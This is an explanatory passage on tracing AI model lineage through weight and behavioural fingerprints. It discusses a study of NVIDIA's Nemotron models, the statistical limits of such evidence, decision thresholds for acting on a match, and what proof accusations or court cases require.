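The best check on an attribution method is a case where the answer is already known. NVIDIA's Nemotron models provide one because NVIDIA has documented that some started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama models, and others from weights it trained itself. In August 2026, *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues) tested whether these differences were still detectable.

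The researchers used Cisco's Model Provenance Kit to compare five measures calculated from the models' weights. They also used a method from the company VAIL, which gave each model the same input tokens and compared how the output scores responded. They call this a behavioural fingerprint, but it requires those scores, which a chatbot's text doesn't include, so it wouldn't work on NightDesk.

For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed its nearest neighbours, meaning the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue of 184 and the 100 most similar in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. They then counted the Qwen models among these neighbours and averaged the counts within each group.

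| | By weights (Cisco) | By behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen's share of neighbours: Nemotron models from Qwen weights | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| Nemotron models from NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Nemotron models from Llama weights | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |

Qwen was 1.74 times as common among the neighbours of the Qwen-based models as in the catalogue when neighbours were identified by weights, and 1.89 times as common when they were identified by behaviour. Both methods also put the three groups in the expected order. To see how easily chance could produce that order, the researchers randomly reassigned the individual results to the groups 100,000 times. No reassignment of the weight results fitted the order as well as the real data, and only one reassignment of the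 behaviour results did.

Agreement between the methods makes some errors less likely, because a mistake in how Cisco samples the weights or a poor choice of input tokens by VAIL would affect only one of the two calculations. The researchers also looked at Google and Meta models, which have no documented Qwen weights. Cisco reports that Qwen was not consistently more common among these models' neighbours than in the catalogues, so having many Qwen models in a catalogue doesn't produce the pattern by itself.

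But both methods can be wrong for the same reason. A model built from Qwen's weights normally keeps Qwen's architecture, which could influence both fingerprints even if the inherited weight values didn't. The researchers would need models that use Qwen's architecture but were trained from scratch to separate the two causes, and the Google and Meta models don't provide that comparison. Some of the Nemotron models may also be closely related, and random reassignment treats them as separate cases, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

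The NVIDIA-trained group shows why behaviour can be misleading evidence of a model's origin. These models didn't start from Qwen's weights, but Qwen models make up 20.4 per cent of their closest neighbours by behaviour, compared with 14.9 per cent of the catalogue. When neighbours are chosen by weights instead, Qwen is no more common among them than in the catalogue. NVIDIA has documented using Qwen models to generate training data, which might explain the difference, as might similar training methods.

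These results describe a tendency in a group and can't be used to identify the origin of a single model. When models are compared by weights, an average of about three of each model's 15 neighbours (20.9 per cent) are Qwen models, compared with about two expected from the catalogue. The other twelve belong to other families, even though this group's documentation names Qwen as the ancestor. The average also doesn't show how much the models in the group differ, since it would be about the same if a third of them had nine Qwen neighbours each and the rest had almost none. An investigator who found three Qwen neighbours for a model of unknown origin would therefore learn very little about where it came from.

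Chang and colleagues say their results agree with the documented lineage but are not an independent reconstruction of how NVIDIA trained the models. They also used documentation, not the fingerprints, to decide which models counted as Qwen-based. Two companies with an interest in such tools carried out the study, so it would be useful for others to repeat it, preferably reporting results for each model.

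### How much proof is enough

The proof needed depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *A* be the cost of acting against an unrelated model, *B* the cost of ignoring a real derivative, and *p* the probability that the model is a derivative. Acting wrongly costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, and failing to act costs *pB*. Acting is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

In an internal review, *A* is usually small. Suppose that checking a model for Tarn's security flaw takes one day, while leaving the flaw in place would do as much harm as losing 20 days of work. The threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent, and the 31 per cent from a single test is well above it. The company would spend about 14 days checking the flagged models and find four or five derivatives among them. It should still confirm the flaw in each model before withdrawing that model.

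A public accusation can damage a company even if the accuser later withdraws it. If a false accusation does 20 times as much harm as a missed derivative, the threshold for making one rises to 95 per cent. One *Stemma* match in a broad search falls far short of that, and two matches reach it only if their errors are almost independent.

Cisco has published a standard for such claims, the Model Provenance Constitution. Two models count as related only if a causal chain connects their weights, whether through further training, distillation, merging or another conversion. Similar architecture, a shared tokenizer or the same training data isn't enough. Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence:

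- official documentation that names the parent model and how the new one was made from it
- verification of the model files, by matching hashes, comparing layers or repeating the derivation
- third-party analysis that has passed peer review or is widely cited

The last of these is the weakest, because people may cite an analysis for its interesting accusation without having checked it. HonestAGI's claim about Huawei's Pangu model quickly attracted attention, although its main statistic was poor evidence.

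When the evidence is unclear, Cisco treats two models as unrelated. It argues that a false match has immediate consequences, such as a licensing accusation, while later reviews and audits will catch a missed relationship. This rule is sensible for accusations but poor for a security review, because there may be no later audit, and the flawed model would then stay in use.

An accuser should also claim only what the evidence supports. Matching weights alone don't justify saying that Corvid's start-up copied Tarn-Free. Claims about training on another model's answers need particular care. Cisco's standard counts formal distillation as a relationship, but not training on another model's synthetic data alone, and the line between the two isn't always clear. Before publishing, an accuser should set the threshold for a match, test unrelated models of similar design, and ask the accused developer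 for an explanation. The published report should include enough detail for others to repeat the work.

Winning a court case takes more than showing that one model probably descends from another. In civil cases in England and the United States, a claimant usually has to show that each necessary fact is more likely true than not, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Tarn's developer might have to show that the start-up obtained Tarn's weights, used them to make Corvid and broke a licence that bound it. A test result is mainly evidence of whether Corvid was made from Tarn's weights.

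A lawyer might misstate the result by telling the court that, because only 1 per cent of unrelated models would match, Corvid is 99 per cent certain to be a copy. In the search of 1,000 models, the probability that it was a copy was 31 per cent. An expert witness would need to explain how the investigator came to suspect Corvid, how many models the investigator tested, and how often the test is wrong for models like these.

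*Stemma* describes its scores as statistical evidence and says nobody should use them as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. It recommends considering them together with documentation, licences, development records and other technical evidence. A court can order a company to produce such records, but an outside investigator usually can't. For Corvid, these might include the start-up's download history, saved versions of the model from early in training, and the settings file that names the weights training started from.
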